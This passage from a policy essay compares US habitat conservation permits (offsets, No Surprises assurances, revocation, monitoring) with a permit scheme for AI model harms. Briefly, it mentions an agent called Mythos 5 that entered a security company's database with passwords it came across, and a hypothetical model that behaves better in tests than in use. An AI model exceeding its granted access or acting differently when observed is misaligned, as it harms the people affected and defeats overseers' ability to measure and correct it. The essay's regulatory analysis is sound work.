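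The group argued that Buckeye had to save as many individual bats as it practicably could before it offset the rest. Some lawyers had read the Act the same way, including Eubanks (2015) in *Subverting Congress' Intent*. The D.C. Circuit called this reading plausible but preferred the Service's. The Service read "minimize and mitigate" as a single duty, concerned with impacts on the population. Under that reading, if minimizing and mitigating together fully make up for the effect on the species, the applicant doesn't have to show that it could do no more.

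The Service still lost part of the case under a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study reasonable alternatives. The Service had ignored a feasible one that would have killed fewer bats. In *Gerber v. Norton* (2002), the same court had required officials to judge practicability for themselves. The developer in that case had said a layout less harmful to an endangered squirrel was impracticable, and the Service had never made its own finding.

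### Reducing the assistant's harm

For AI, Congress would have to reject both parts of the Service's reading. If only effects on the whole population of users mattered, 1,000 injured people among 100 million would hardly count. And if an offset could replace a safeguard, the developer could pay for a helpline and leave a known fault in its product. The rule Union Neighbors wanted for bats, which counts individuals and puts minimising harm before offsetting it, would suit people better.

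The developer could avoid some harms by refusing accounts to children, or by releasing the assistant without the ability to use computers. Like the night-time shutdown, these restrictions would remove the benefits along with the harm.

Minimising harm keeps most of the benefits. Suppose a second model checks the assistant's replies in the 200,000 crisis conversations each week, at 2 cents a conversation, and stops 60% of the 2,000 dangerous replies. It costs $4,000 a week, or about $3.30 for each of the 1,200 dangerous replies it prevents. Suppose trained people then review the same conversations, spending ten minutes on each and earning $30 an hour. They cost $1 million a week, or about $1,700 for each dangerous reply prevented if they catch 600 of the remaining 800.

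The automatic check is plainly practicable. Whether the human review is practicable is debatable, partly because strangers would be reading some of the users' most private conversations. The review could also cost far more than $1 million a week. If the filter that finds crisis conversations wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, the reviewers would have another million conversations to read, and the cost would be six times as high. The regulator would need to see the developer's accounts to decide whether it could afford that.

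Staged access would limit the damage from a bad estimate. If the true failure rate were 3% instead of 1%, a release to 1% of users would produce about 60 dangerous replies a week, instead of 6,000, while the developer discovered the error.

When the assistant works on a computer, the developer could confine it to accounts and websites that the user has named and make it ask before it deletes, pays or sends anything. Software could also stop it from using passwords it comes across. Such a block might have kept Mythos 5 out of the security company's database, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. These limits make an agent slower and more annoying to use, so a developer would probably dispute how many are practicable.

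### Ratios, fees and banks

Once an applicant for a wildlife permit has reduced the harm, officials must decide how large an offset to require. For habitat, they usually set a ratio of acres protected or restored to acres destroyed. If a restored acre supports half as many animals as a natural one, and a fifth of restorations fail, replacing 100 acres requires restoring 100 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 250 acres. A ratio below one may be enough if much of the land nearby will remain usable habitat.

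The planners of the Natomas Basin relied on the second argument. The basin covers about 53,000 acres, mostly farmland, on the edge of Sacramento, and the giant garter snake, a threatened species, lives in and around its rice fields. Under the 1997 plan, developers would build on 17,500 acres over 50 years and pay a fee, initially $2,240 an acre, into a fund. The fund would buy half an acre of reserve for every acre developed, and the planners assumed that most of the remaining land would stay in farming. For a larger flood-control scheme in 1991, the Service had recommended roughly three-quarters of an acre for every acre lost.

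In *National Wildlife Federation v. Babbitt* (2000), Judge Levi of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California overturned the approval of Sacramento's permit. He accepted measuring habitat instead of counting snakes, which are too reclusive for a count. But the Service had almost no evidence that developers could not pay more, apart from "common and local wisdom" that a fee of $2,000 to $2,500 was practicable. He held that a fee set at the minimum the species needed did not meet the standard.

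His ruling is hard to reconcile with the later one on bats, in which a full offset was enough, but a 2014 Montana case suggests how both might hold. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Case law regarding habitat conservation plans*, the court found limited scientific support for the claim that a logging plan would fully make up for its harm to grizzly bears, and faulted the Service for not examining whether more mitigation was practicable. Under this approach, an applicant with a doubtful offset has to show that it has done all it can. Natomas kept its ratio in the end. According to the California Planning & Development Report, a state court reviewing a revised plan accepted that acre-for-acre replacement was neither feasible nor necessary.

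A Natomas developer paid its fee and left others to find the land later. With a conservation bank, a landowner first protects or improves habitat, then sells credits to developers who need offsets. Taylor counts about 230 banks for species and more than 2,900 for wetlands. A builder who buys a wetland credit also transfers legal responsibility for the offset to the seller. If a bank has credits available in the same watershed, the Corps generally requires builders to use it before turning to a fee programme.

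Fee programmes can fall behind because they collect the money before they do the restoration work. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana DNR wetlands program found out of compliance by federal government* (2026) reports that Indiana's programme stopped selling credits in two areas where it owed too many. At the end of 2025, it was behind by 48 wetland credits and more than 36,600 stream credits in one of those areas, Upper White. The state blamed development pressure around Indianapolis.

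### Whether the offsets arrived

For years, the Corps often did not know whether builders had delivered their offsets. GAO's *Wetlands Protection* (2005) examined 249 files in seven of the Corps' 38 districts. In 152 of those files, the permit holder had to do the offset work itself. The Corps had required monitoring reports in 89 of those cases but had evidence of receiving them in only 21, and it had inspected 15% of the 152. Banks did better, as 70% of the 60 that owed reports had sent at least one. In some cases officials could not enforce the offset because they had not written the requirements into the permit.

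When GAO's auditors returned, they reviewed 85 files in three districts and found that reports and inspections had become more common. But some files listed a sum for the financial guarantee without explaining it, and others described the guarantee only in general terms. GAO also could not compare the timing of the offsets with the timing of the damage, because the Corps doesn't keep comprehensive data on the timing.

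These audits mostly measured supervision, and a well-supervised wetland can still be in poor condition. *An Evaluation of Compensatory Mitigation Projects* (Lee, Callaway and Ambrose, 2008) selected 143 permit files from across California and evaluated the work in the field. Ambrose, Lee and Callaway found that, across 129 projects, permit holders met 73% of their conditions on average, and 46% of projects met all of them. The California State Water Board, which commissioned the study, concluded that the state was maintaining its wetland acreage but that the biological health of some replacements was low. A regulator that credited an AI developer for each dollar it gave to a helpline could similarly end up with a well-funded service that helped few people.

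### Offsetting harm to people

Suppose the assistant's dangerous replies cause 1,040 deaths a year, as in the earlier example. The developer pays for a crisis line that saves 2,000 people who have never used the assistant, and claims to have more than offset the harm. The argument against this claim has three premises:

1. An offset makes good a harm only if it restores the loss to whoever suffered it.
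2. When a project kills protected animals, wildlife law treats the loss as the population's, and other animals can restore it.
3. When a product kills a person, the loss is that person's, and a benefit to somebody else does not restore it.

So the crisis line can't make up for the 1,040 deaths, although the same reasoning allows an offset for bats. The third premise resembles John Rawls's objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons by treating gains and losses to different people as if they belonged to one person.

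A utilitarian would reject the first premise, because 960 fewer people die each year with both the assistant and the crisis line than with neither, and a regulator that refused to allow this would be letting those people die. That is a good reason to fund crisis lines, but it doesn't settle what the developer owes the people it harmed. A driver who runs someone over still owes something to the victim's family, even after giving a hospital enough money to save two strangers.

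The third premise is easier to challenge before anyone has been hurt. If the crisis line served the assistant's own users, and lowered each user's risk by more than the assistant raised it, all of them would have reason to accept the arrangement in advance, much as people accept a vaccine with rare side effects. A regulator could reasonably count such a benefit when comparing users' risk with the ceiling. But this reasoning fails when the risk and the benefit go to different people.

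Compensation funds avoid the problem by paying the injured person. If a scam costs a user $5,000, a fund can restore the whole loss. It can also pay for the care of someone with a lasting injury, but after a death it can help only the family. Since the 1980s the United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries. It collects a tax of 75 cents on most doses, pays $250,000 for a death and doesn't require families to prove fault. At that rate, the assistant's 1,040 deaths would cost its developer $260 million a year, or half a cent per conversation.

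Compensation costs too little to replace the duty to minimise harm. With the filter's mistakes included, the human reviewers would cost $312 million a year and prevent 312 deaths. Compensation for those deaths would cost $78 million, so a developer that compared only these costs would let them happen.

Insurance also pays the people who are hurt, up to the policy's limit, and an insurer can demand safeguards before it agrees to cover a product. A bond is money or a guarantee that the regulator can draw on if the developer doesn't pay. Both make it more likely that injured people will receive what they are owed, but they aren't offsets in the wildlife sense because they don't create a new benefit to set against the harm.

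### Securing the money before approval

Judge Levi also objected to how the Natomas permit's plan was funded. The Act requires the applicant to "ensure" adequate funding, but Sacramento had refused to cover a shortfall, and the Service had given way. The plan allowed the fee to rise, but only for future building, and by no more than 50% for most expenses. If the fund ran short after developers had built on the city's land, there might be nobody left to charge.

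The city replied that the Service could always revoke the permit, and called this threat the strongest protection possible. The judge was not persuaded that the threat met the requirement. The threat would work even less well for AI, because revoking the assistant's permit would cut off the income the developer was supposed to use to pay victims.

However, applicants for habitat permits seldom need to have the money when they get the permit, though they must show they will be able to pay (Camacho, Taylor and Kelly, 2015, *Lessons from Area-wide, Multi-agency Habitat Conservation Plans in California*). The paper warns that a plan with a single developer can fail if the developer goes bankrupt, and that income from fees drops when building slows.

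An AI company could lose value much faster than land does. Suppose investors value a chatbot company at $1 billion when the regulator approves its product. Two years later, the company goes bankrupt while families are suing it over users' deaths, and its platform sells for $30 million.

Whatever caused the collapse, a regulator that had relied on the company's earlier valuation would have badly overestimated its ability to pay. In a bankruptcy, people with injury claims usually wait behind secured lenders and the costs of the case. If ten families each had a valid claim for $10 million, the whole sale price would cover less than a third of what they were owed, even if it all went to them. The buyer in such a sale usually takes the business free of old claims, and could keep the service running after the company that owed compensation is gone.

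A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to secure the money before launch through a bond, a trust or a bank guarantee. If the assistant's developer declared 2,700 dangerous replies a week, to allow for uncertainty, payments at the vaccine fund's rate would come to about $351 million a year. Because many families would take time to come forward, the regulator could require security for three years of claims, or about $1.05 billion. It could also scale the sum with use. A newcomer with 1 million users and the same rate of harm would have to secure about $10 million, and more as its product grew.

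## Assurances to the permit holder when circumstances change

A developer that has paid for safeguards and secured money for victims will want to know whether the regulator can later require more. Since 1994, the wildlife agencies have promised holders of incidental take permits that they won't. Under this No Surprises assurance, a company that follows its plan doesn't have to commit more land or money, even if the plan fails to protect the species.

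### The No Surprises rule

Before 1994, every plan had to include a clause letting the agencies change its terms whenever they thought it necessary. According to the California Planning & Development Report, landowners saw little reason to pay for a plan the government could rewrite. The Department of the Interior's *Administration's New Assurance Policy Tells Landowners* (1994) announced that the agencies would no longer make new demands on anyone who kept to an approved plan.

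Spirit of the Sage Council, a California conservation group, sued over how the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service had adopted the policy. In a settlement, the agencies agreed to ask for public comments and reconsider the policy as a formal regulation. They received more than 800 comments and kept the assurances to permit holders in their *Habitat Conservation Plan Assurances ("No Surprises") Rule* (1998).

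A permit holder's obligations under the rule depend on whether the people who wrote the plan could have foreseen the problem. If they could reasonably have anticipated it, as with a fire in a fire-prone area, it is a changed circumstance. An unforeseen circumstance is one that they could not reasonably have anticipated and that seriously worsens the species' condition. The agencies give the eruption of Mount St. Helens as their example.

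| Event | What the permit holder must do | Who pays for anything more |
|---|---|---|
| A fire, where the plan includes a response to fires | Carry out that response at its own expense | The public, if anyone |
| A fire, where the plan doesn't mention fires | Nothing extra, unless it agrees | The public, if anyone |
| An eruption that nobody could have anticipated | Adjust its existing conservation work, without giving more land, water or money | The public, if anyone |

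The agencies have to prove that an unforeseen circumstance exists before they can ask for an adjustment. If a plan funds both predator control and captive breeding, and one works much better, the agencies can ask the holder to do more of it and less of the other. They can't ask for anything that raises the holder's total cost.

The rule's weak point is that the applicant writes the plan and can save money by leaving out events it can easily foresee, such as a fire. Officials can refuse to approve a plan with an obvious gap, but if they miss the gap, the applicant never has to pay to address the omitted event. Camacho argues in *Making Regulation Evolve* that the rule gives applicants a strong incentive to keep the list of foreseeable events short.

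The assurances last as long as the permit. Most permits run 10 to 75 years, and the environmental group Defenders of Wildlife told the Senate in 1999 that some assurances lasted up to 100 years.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

The agencies defended the promise because they thought a plan with fixed terms would do more for a species than no plan. More than half of listed species had 80% of their habitat on non-federal land. Landowners were clearing thousands of acres of it each year, and only a handful had applied for permits. The agencies could also cite Congress's 1982 conference report, which said that lenders and developers would need "adequate assurances" before they invested in long projects.

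Applications rose sharply in the 1990s. No Surprises may not explain all of the increase, because the usual count starts in 1992, two years before the policy, and the Clinton administration was also making other parts of the programme more attractive. Approvals have since slowed, although the policy is still in force. Certainty about the terms seems to attract mainly companies that already think they need a permit.

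In 1996, 167 scientists objected that the policy assumed "a world of certainty that does not, has not, and will never exist". Defenders of Wildlife added that no other environmental law gave private companies this kind of immunity from the consequences of their actions.

The agencies nearly conceded the second point. They had also proposed a "permit shield", under which anyone who complied with a permit would count as complying with the Act, whatever happened later. They dropped it partly because the court decision supporting it concerned hazardous-waste permits, which last at most ten years and which the Environmental Protection Agency can change when new information comes in.

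Other commenters asked where the money would come from if a plan failed. The agencies answered that only Congress could create a guaranteed fund, but that they could still buy or exchange land, restore habitat or move animals as far as their budgets allowed. They also argued that lacking guaranteed money to rescue a species was no different from lacking guaranteed money to enforce the Act.

That is accurate, but the government took on the risk without setting aside money to cover it. Taylor reports that the agencies rarely do the extra conservation work that a failing plan needs. As a result, a mistake in the plan usually harms the species.

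### Revoking a permit

The agencies' one remaining way out was to revoke the permit. In 1999 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued a rule on when it would do so. Spirit of the Sage Council, which was already challenging No Surprises in court, added this rule to its lawsuit. In December 2003 a federal court in Washington threw out the revocation rule because the Service had not given the public a proper chance to comment. Six months later the court barred the Service from approving new permits with No Surprises assurances until it had redone the revocation rule with proper public comment.

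The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered Species Act Incidental Take Permit Revocation Regulations* (2004) reissued the same rule on the court's deadline. Officials may revoke a permit, even when the holder has kept to its plan, if continuing the project would appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery and nobody has fixed the problem in time. The Service called revocation a last resort, to be used only after trying other remedies.

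Some of the roughly 250 commenters complained that the public would have to pay for a rescue before the Service could act against the permit. A few instead wanted a guarantee that a company following its plan could never lose its permit, even if the species was heading for extinction. In 2007 the court upheld both the revocation rule and No Surprises.

Officials can revoke most other wildlife permits sooner, when a population has declined so far that the permitted activity would harm its maintenance or recovery. J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *13.28 Permit revocation* (2024) reproduces the general regulation, which exempts incidental take permits from revocation for this reason. A plan can therefore do much more damage than expected without giving officials a reason to revoke the permit, as long as the species as a whole isn't in danger.

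Revocation is also rare when the holder is at fault, even though the Act then requires it. When Camacho checked the Service's database in 2006, it listed more than 450 plans and no revocations. He cites a Florida case in which the Service left a county's permit in place despite evidence of repeated violations, and a court upheld that decision. One reason is that most of the damage happens early, and revoking a permit after the houses are built doesn't restore the habitat.

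*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bartel* (2006) shows what can happen when a plan's assumptions fail. San Diego had a 50-year permit whose coverage included several species that live in vernal pools, shallow hollows that fill with winter rain. The plan relied partly on federal wetland permits to protect the pools. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act did not reach many isolated waters, which put much of that protection in doubt. Because of No Surprises, the Service could not make the city provide replacement protection. A federal judge found the protection for these species inadequate and stopped the city from using the permit for projects that would destroy their pools. The city later gave up its permit coverage for those species and wrote a separate plan for them.

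The ruling did not overturn No Surprises, and the next major revision of the permit rules, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Enhancement of Survival and Incidental Take Permits* (2024), kept it. That revision aimed mainly to save applicants time and money. It also allowed permits that cover only species not yet on the endangered list. The Service did not require anyone to re-examine older permits. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the agencies are considering whether to update the rules on habitat plans to match the 2026 repeal of the definition of "harm", so further changes may follow.

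### How often plans adapted

The agencies answered critics of fixed terms with adaptive management, which means running a plan as an experiment. The permit holder sets measurable goals, monitors the results and changes its methods based on what it learns. In contingency planning, by contrast, the holder agrees in advance on a known response to a known event, such as replanting after a fire. Federal officials insist on adaptive management only where missing data would otherwise put the species at significant risk, but Camacho and colleagues note that California's conservation planning law requires it in every plan.

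Most plans did not provide for changes, according to the available counts, which Camacho gathered. Harding and colleagues studied 43 plans and found that 15 had some way to change as new information came in. A Seattle newspaper looked at 88 large plans that the agencies approved between 1995 and 2004, and found that 25 had provisions for changing the plan if its protections failed. These figures show only what the plans allowed, and Camacho found no systematic study of whether permit holders had ever used the provisions.

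Plans were least likely to allow for changes when the data on mitigation were insufficient, which is when they most needed to adapt. Only 45% of those cases included some discussion of changing the methods later, compared with 77% of cases with sufficient data.

The biologist George Wilhere suggested in 2002 that a permit holder does better financially by not finding out whether its plan works, because research it pays for may show that the plan is failing and that the holder owes more mitigation. No Surprises strengthens this incentive by giving the holder the same promise whether or not its plan can adapt.

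Some permit holders adapted anyway. Defenders of Wildlife praised Washington State's forestry department for agreeing to pay if its research led to changes that cost more than expected. Of the 24 plan holders in the group's sample, only the department combined research and adaptation with such a commitment. In western Riverside County, California, monitoring showed that a protected butterfly was moving to higher ground. The reserve had enough high ground for it, and researchers used models to work out which areas and corridors it would need next.

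### A fixed promise about a changing technology

A 50-year promise about a forest is risky, but AI changes much faster than forests do. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and most of its tasks involve software. If that pace held, task length would grow over a permit of T months by a factor of

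2^(T/3.6)

This factor is about 10 for a one-year permit, 100 for two years and 1,000 for three. Suppose the hypothetical assistant can complete a 20-hour task when the permit begins. Its successor would complete tasks of 200 hours, or five working weeks, after one year, and of 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, after three. This calculation assumes the pace holds. It is not a forecast, and nobody knows how long the pace will last.

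Longer tasks don't necessarily mean more harm, and the assistant's advice about medicines might well improve over the same period. But a safeguard that suits an agent working for an afternoon, such as asking the user to approve each payment, may be useless for one that works unattended for weeks. A permit for a single version of the assistant would avoid part of this problem, because that version's abilities would stay much the same, but people would still find new uses for it and criminals would find new ways around its safeguards.

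A No Surprises promise would leave the public exposed to the harm from such changes. Suppose the assistant's developer declares 2,000 dangerous replies a week, then learns six months later that the true figure is 6,000, because the model gave fewer dangerous replies in tests than in use. The regulator could ask the developer to move money from one safeguard to another but could not ask for more money. Over the remaining six months of a one-year permit, the assistant would give 104,000 more dangerous replies than declared. Over the remaining two and a half years of a three-year permit, the excess would be 520,000.

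The wildlife agencies could, in principle, make up for a failing plan by buying land themselves, but a government can't retrain a company's model or add a safeguard to a product it doesn't run. It could pay the victims, but only the developer can fix the assistant or withdraw it. If the permit excused the developer from doing either, the harm would continue.

AI developers also have a weaker claim to long-term certainty. A homebuilder may need decades to sell the houses that pay for its roads and sewers, but an AI developer that replaces its model every few months needs to know only that it can sell each one for perhaps a year. The regulator could protect the developer's longer-term investments, above all in data centres, by keeping the conditions for approval stable, without freezing the terms for each product.

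The distinction between changed and unforeseen circumstances would also need redrawing. The details of a new trick for getting past the assistant's safeguards may surprise everyone, but any developer can foresee that somebody will find one. The same goes for a sudden rise in use or a rival's discovery of a better safeguard. If a developer didn't have to respond to events missing from its plan, it would gain by writing a short plan. It should have to respond to every event a competent developer would have foreseen, whether or not the plan mentions it.

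### Legal protection in return for disclosure

Several American lawmakers have proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which a company discloses risks and commits to reducing them in return for relief from some legal duty.

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025, but Congress has not enacted it. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have federal regulations waived or modified for an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks it foresaw and how it would limit them. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

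The Act would make little difference to the assistant's everyday harm, because hardly any federal regulation forbids it. It would matter more to a company selling AI for medical diagnosis or financial advice, where detailed rules already exist. Two years is a short time for a habitat plan, but at the pace METR reports, task length would grow a hundredfold in that time. Renewals would therefore matter more than the first approval, since a company could keep its waiver while its product changed greatly.

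California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, dealt with lawsuits rather than regulations. As first drafted, it would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. It adopted SB 53 instead, which gives developers no such defence.

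SB 813 came closer to offering the protection from injury claims that an AI developer would want from an incidental-harm permit. It also had the permit's main drawback. An injured user could lose a claim because a certifier had approved the model before anyone knew about the fault that caused the injury.

Utah offers such a bargain. Under a 2024 law, a company can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The agreement specifies safeguards and restricts how the company may use its product. In return, the state relaxes specified rules or penalties. An agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for another 12. In 2025 the legislature extended the law to July 2027.

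The early agreements covered narrow uses. In January 2026 Utah announced one with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. Officials could learn a lot from such a trial, because they know which drugs the system may renew and can check each decision against medical standards. A similar agreement would be much harder to write for a general assistant that people use for almost anything.

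### Short terms, expiry and reopeners

A one-year permit limits how long a mistake can last but requires more paperwork. San Bruno's application took about four months from filing to permit, so a developer on the same timetable would spend a third of each year renewing. The regulator could shorten this by examining only what had changed, but it would need enough staff to notice changes that the developer played down.

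How a permit ends matters as much as how long it lasts. Automatic expiry suits AI better than a permit that continues until officials revoke it, because the developer has most of the evidence. With automatic expiry, the developer has to prove that the product still meets the conditions, rather than officials having to prove that something is wrong.

But automatic expiry could prove as hard to enforce as revocation, because few officials would want to cut off 100 million people over a late form or a disputed test result. A gradual lapse would be easier to enforce. The assistant might first lose the ability to operate computers, then stop accepting new users, and shut down only if the developer still hadn't satisfied the regulator after several months.

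Even a year is too long to wait if the harm triples in the second month, so the permit would also need reopeners, conditions that let the regulator change the terms early. During the 1998 rulemaking, many commenters asked for a reopener that would apply if monitoring showed a plan was missing its goals. The agencies replied that they could already suspend or revoke a permit if the holder broke its terms, but that didn't cover holders who had followed a plan that didn't work. The Service's current permits for wind farms that kill eagles contain such a reopener.

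A badly chosen trigger can reopen a permit for no good reason. Camacho and colleagues describe a plan for the fringe-toed lizard of California's Coachella Valley. The count of lizards fell between 1988 and 1990, and officials took this to mean that the conservation measures were inadequate. The real cause was a two-year drought, and by 1992 the population had reached its highest recorded level. Counting the assistant's dangerous replies could lead to the same mistake. If a celebrity's suicide doubled the number of users in crisis, the number of dangerous replies would double too, even though the assistant was no worse. A trigger based on the share of crisis conversations that include a dangerous reply would avoid this.

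Chance can also set off a trigger. Suppose reviewers grade 10,000 crisis conversations a month, and the declared failure rate of 1% is correct. They would find about 100 dangerous replies in an average month, but 120 or more in roughly one month out of 36. With a trigger of 120, the regulator would reopen nearly three in ten permits within a year even though their declared rates were correct. With a trigger of 135, it would almost never reopen a permit by mistake, and it would still detect a true rate of 1.5% in about nine months out of ten.

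Developers would object that reopeners bring back the uncertainty that kept landowners away before 1994. In guidance issued in 2000, the wildlife agencies partly solved this problem by telling applicants who used adaptive management to state in advance the full range of changes they might have to make. The assistant's permit could likewise state in advance that, if the failure rate passed the trigger, the developer would have to pay up to $6 million a week for human review of crisis conversations. The developer would then know its largest possible bill before launch and could decide whether the product was still worth releasing.

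No such limit should apply if the assistant turns out to be able to help someone cause a catastrophe. If a developer discovers in March that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it shouldn't be able to rely on terms the regulator agreed to in January. The regulator would need the power to suspend the permit that day, whatever it cost the developer.

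## Monitoring harm after approval

A reopener is useless if nobody notices that the harm has grown. After approving a project, a regulator needs to know whether the permit holder did what it promised, how much harm occurred, and whether the mitigation worked. Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. A wind farm may slow its blades on every night its permit specifies and still kill twice as many bats as it declared, because more bats fly through the site than anyone expected. Or it may kill few bats, but none move into the woodland it planted to compensate for those deaths.

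### The permit holder's own reports

Under wildlife law, the permit holder does most of the monitoring itself. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Monitoring and Adaptive Management*, another chapter of the agencies' 2016 handbook, makes the applicant responsible for designing the monitoring, carrying it out and evaluating the results, ideally with help from government biologists. The chapter suggests that the holder's annual report state how many animals of each species the project took, what conservation work the holder did, what it spent and whether it broke any permit terms. Officials review the report and are supposed to write a memo each year on whether the holder complied. They may visit the site or look at aerial images to check.

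The No Surprises assurance also covers monitoring. If officials realise years later that the surveys don't provide the information they need, they can't demand more than the plan provides for. The handbook therefore advises them to consult a statistician early and to work out beforehand how large a sample they would need to detect a real change.

The hardest thing to determine is whether the mitigation worked, because a permit holder can restore habitat that the animals then ignore. The Washington State Department of Natural Resources' *Monitoring and Reporting* has a separate category for this, validation monitoring, which tests whether the habitat a plan produces causes the intended benefit to the animals.

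For the hypothetical assistant, checking compliance would mean confirming that the second model reviews replies to people in crisis. Measuring harm would mean counting the dangerous replies that still reach users. Validation would require evidence that fewer people were hurt, which the developer seldom has. Some of that evidence could come from outside organisations such as poison centres, which could ask callers whether a chatbot had suggested the dose.

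### Missing records

Nobody knows how well habitat conservation plans have worked overall, partly because so much of the paperwork is missing. Carter, Malcom and Harl (2021), in *A Database of Habitat Conservation Plans and Related Documents*, tried to collect it. They requested federal records under the Freedom of Information Act and used software to gather documents available online. They obtained 6,290 documents from 601 plans.

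In *Habitat Conservation Plans Under the Endangered Species Act* (2025), Harl, Madden and colleagues examined 629 plans covering 748 species in 38 states and territories. They checked whether each plan had the required documents and adequate monitoring, and whether conservation measures were consistent across plans. The measures were often inconsistent, and so many documents were missing that the researchers had difficulty quantifying the programme's effect, or even the quality of its monitoring.

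Harl works for Defenders of Wildlife, which campaigns for stronger protection and has used the study to call for a central database. A missing report also doesn't prove that nobody did the monitoring, since the report may be in a local office, but officials can't act on a report they can't find.

Owley (2015), in *Keeping Track of Conservation*, shows how hard the search can be. She tried to trace the mitigation under four Californian plans, including San Bruno's. When she began in 2003, nobody she reached at the Fish and Wildlife Service knew where to find the San Bruno plan or its permit. The county was the permit holder, but it told her it had no copy either. In 2014 a county official gave her the names of two Service employees, who promptly sent her everything she asked for. The Service had extended the 30-year permit from 2013 to 2043, but its public database still didn't show whether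 the permit had expired.

Even the number of plans is unclear. Owley found 695 in the Service's online records in October 2014, but Taylor cites 918 approvals from the same system between 1997 and 2014 alone. Counting permits instead of plans may explain part of the gap, since Owley found 805 permits.

Federal projects, which the agencies review under section 7 of the Act, have had similar problems. According to Scientific American's *Biologists aren't keeping track of endangered species, GAO says*, government auditors found that the Service did not track which projects followed its recommendations. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity had earlier reviewed 28 of the Service's opinions on the endangered southwestern willow flycatcher. None stopped a project, and together they allowed the take of 17 to 20% of the bird's population. An official reviewing one opinion at a time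 could easily miss that total.

An AI developer's records would be easier to search, because its product runs on computers that can log every conversation. But the developer would control the logs, and privacy rules might require it to delete many of them. A regulator would have to specify in the permit what the developer must keep, for how long and in what format.

### What happened to the species

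The most favourable evidence on habitat plans comes from *Endangered species conservation on private land* (Langpap and Kerkvliet, 2012), which found that plans had a significant positive effect on species' recovery, with a greater benefit for species with relatively larger plans. It found no strong evidence that plans covering many species worked better than plans covering few.

Taylor cites a less encouraging study, in which Eichenwald and colleagues (2020) found that most of the lost endangered species habitat was on private land, including land under habitat plans.

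Both findings are hard to interpret without knowing what would have happened if there had been no plan. Species with large plans may also attract more money, research and public sympathy, any of which could help them recover. Statisticians can adjust for such differences only if somebody has recorded them. The loss of habitat on covered land doesn't prove that the plans failed, because the permits allow some loss. Without a permit, the owner might have cleared more of the land or left it alone.

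One remedy is to compare protected species with similar unprotected ones. *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, an economic study of whether the Act's protection helps species, found that non-scientific factors strongly affected which species the government protected, so it compared protected species with others of similar popular appeal and political circumstances. Researchers could compare species with and without habitat plans in the same way.

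San Bruno Mountain has one of the longest records of any plan, but it has no comparison group. About 80% of the mountain is now open space, and the county still sends the Fish and Wildlife Service a report every year. San Mateo County (2015) reported on three endangered butterflies there and compared the number of callippe silverspots seen per hour in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2014. The county's own parks department wrote the latest report, *Year 2024 Activities Report for Federally Listed Species* (Kroencke, Shaw and Boose, 2025).

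The butterflies have survived. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service notes that adult mission blues from San Bruno have been moved to Twin Peaks and Milagra Ridge to build up populations there, and that the callippe silverspot has turned up at a new site nearby, Sign Hill Park.

The mitigation has a weaker record. Callippes lay their eggs only on violas, and houses replaced large fields of these flowers. The Seattle Post-Intelligencer's *Pioneer conservation plan falls short* reported 23 years into the plan that the promised new habitat had not appeared, partly because violas are hard to grow.

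The early butterfly surveys were also poorly suited to measuring trends. Even perfect counts would not show whether the butterflies did better than they would have without the plan. The original planners expected brush to take over the grassland if nobody intervened, but there was no similar unmanaged mountain on which to test this.

A forest plan in northern California is a rare exception. The marbled murrelet is a threatened seabird that nests in old trees. In 1999 the Pacific Lumber Company adopted the plan, which banned most logging in six stands of old forest, about 2,670 hectares, while logging continued elsewhere on its land. Brunk, Chinnici and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the effectiveness of a forest Habitat Conservation Plan*, compared four of these stands with two public forests nearby. Observers watched for breeding behavior and used radar to count murrelets flying inland.

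| Measure | Company's protected stands | Public forests |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of survey stations that murrelets occupied | 46% | 85% |
| Average radar count | 8.7 | 14.8 |
| Yearly change in radar counts, if the trend was the same in both | −12 to −17% | −12 to −17% |
| Yearly change in radar counts, if the trends differed | −10 to −15% | −14 to −20% |

Radar counts on the company's land fell by 12 to 17% a year, or 87 to 95% over the 16 years between the first and last surveys. Counts fell at least as fast in the public forests, and they were lower when the sea was warm, which suggests that fewer birds were trying to breed. Brunk and colleagues concluded that the plan had probably not made the decline worse, although data from the company's land alone would have made it look like a disaster.

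The comparison has limits. One of the researchers works for the Humboldt Redwood Company, which took over the land and the plan in 2008. More importantly, nobody surveyed murrelets on the company's land outside the protected stands, so the study tested whether the mitigation areas worked but did not measure how many birds the permitted logging harmed.

### Estimating deaths from the bodies found

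To measure the harm itself, a permit holder usually has to estimate how much of it the monitoring missed. Crews at wind farms search the ground for dead bats and birds, but some bodies fall outside the search area, scavengers eat others, and the crew overlooks some of the rest. The detection probability is the chance that monitoring finds a given harmful event. If 75% of the bodies fall in the search area, 50% of those last until the next search, and the crew finds 80% of what is left, the detection probability is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3.

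Operators can partly measure a search crew's detection probability by putting out carcasses and recording how many the crew finds and how quickly the others disappear. If a crew with a detection probability of 0.3 finds six bats, the best simple estimate is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 deaths.

That method fails when the crew finds nothing, because zero divided by 0.3 is still zero. The US Geological Survey developed a method called "evidence of absence" for this situation, which uses the detection probability to work out how many deaths could have gone unseen. The basic calculation is simple. If the detection probability is g, and each body is equally likely to be found, the chance of missing all of n deaths is

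(1 − g)ⁿ

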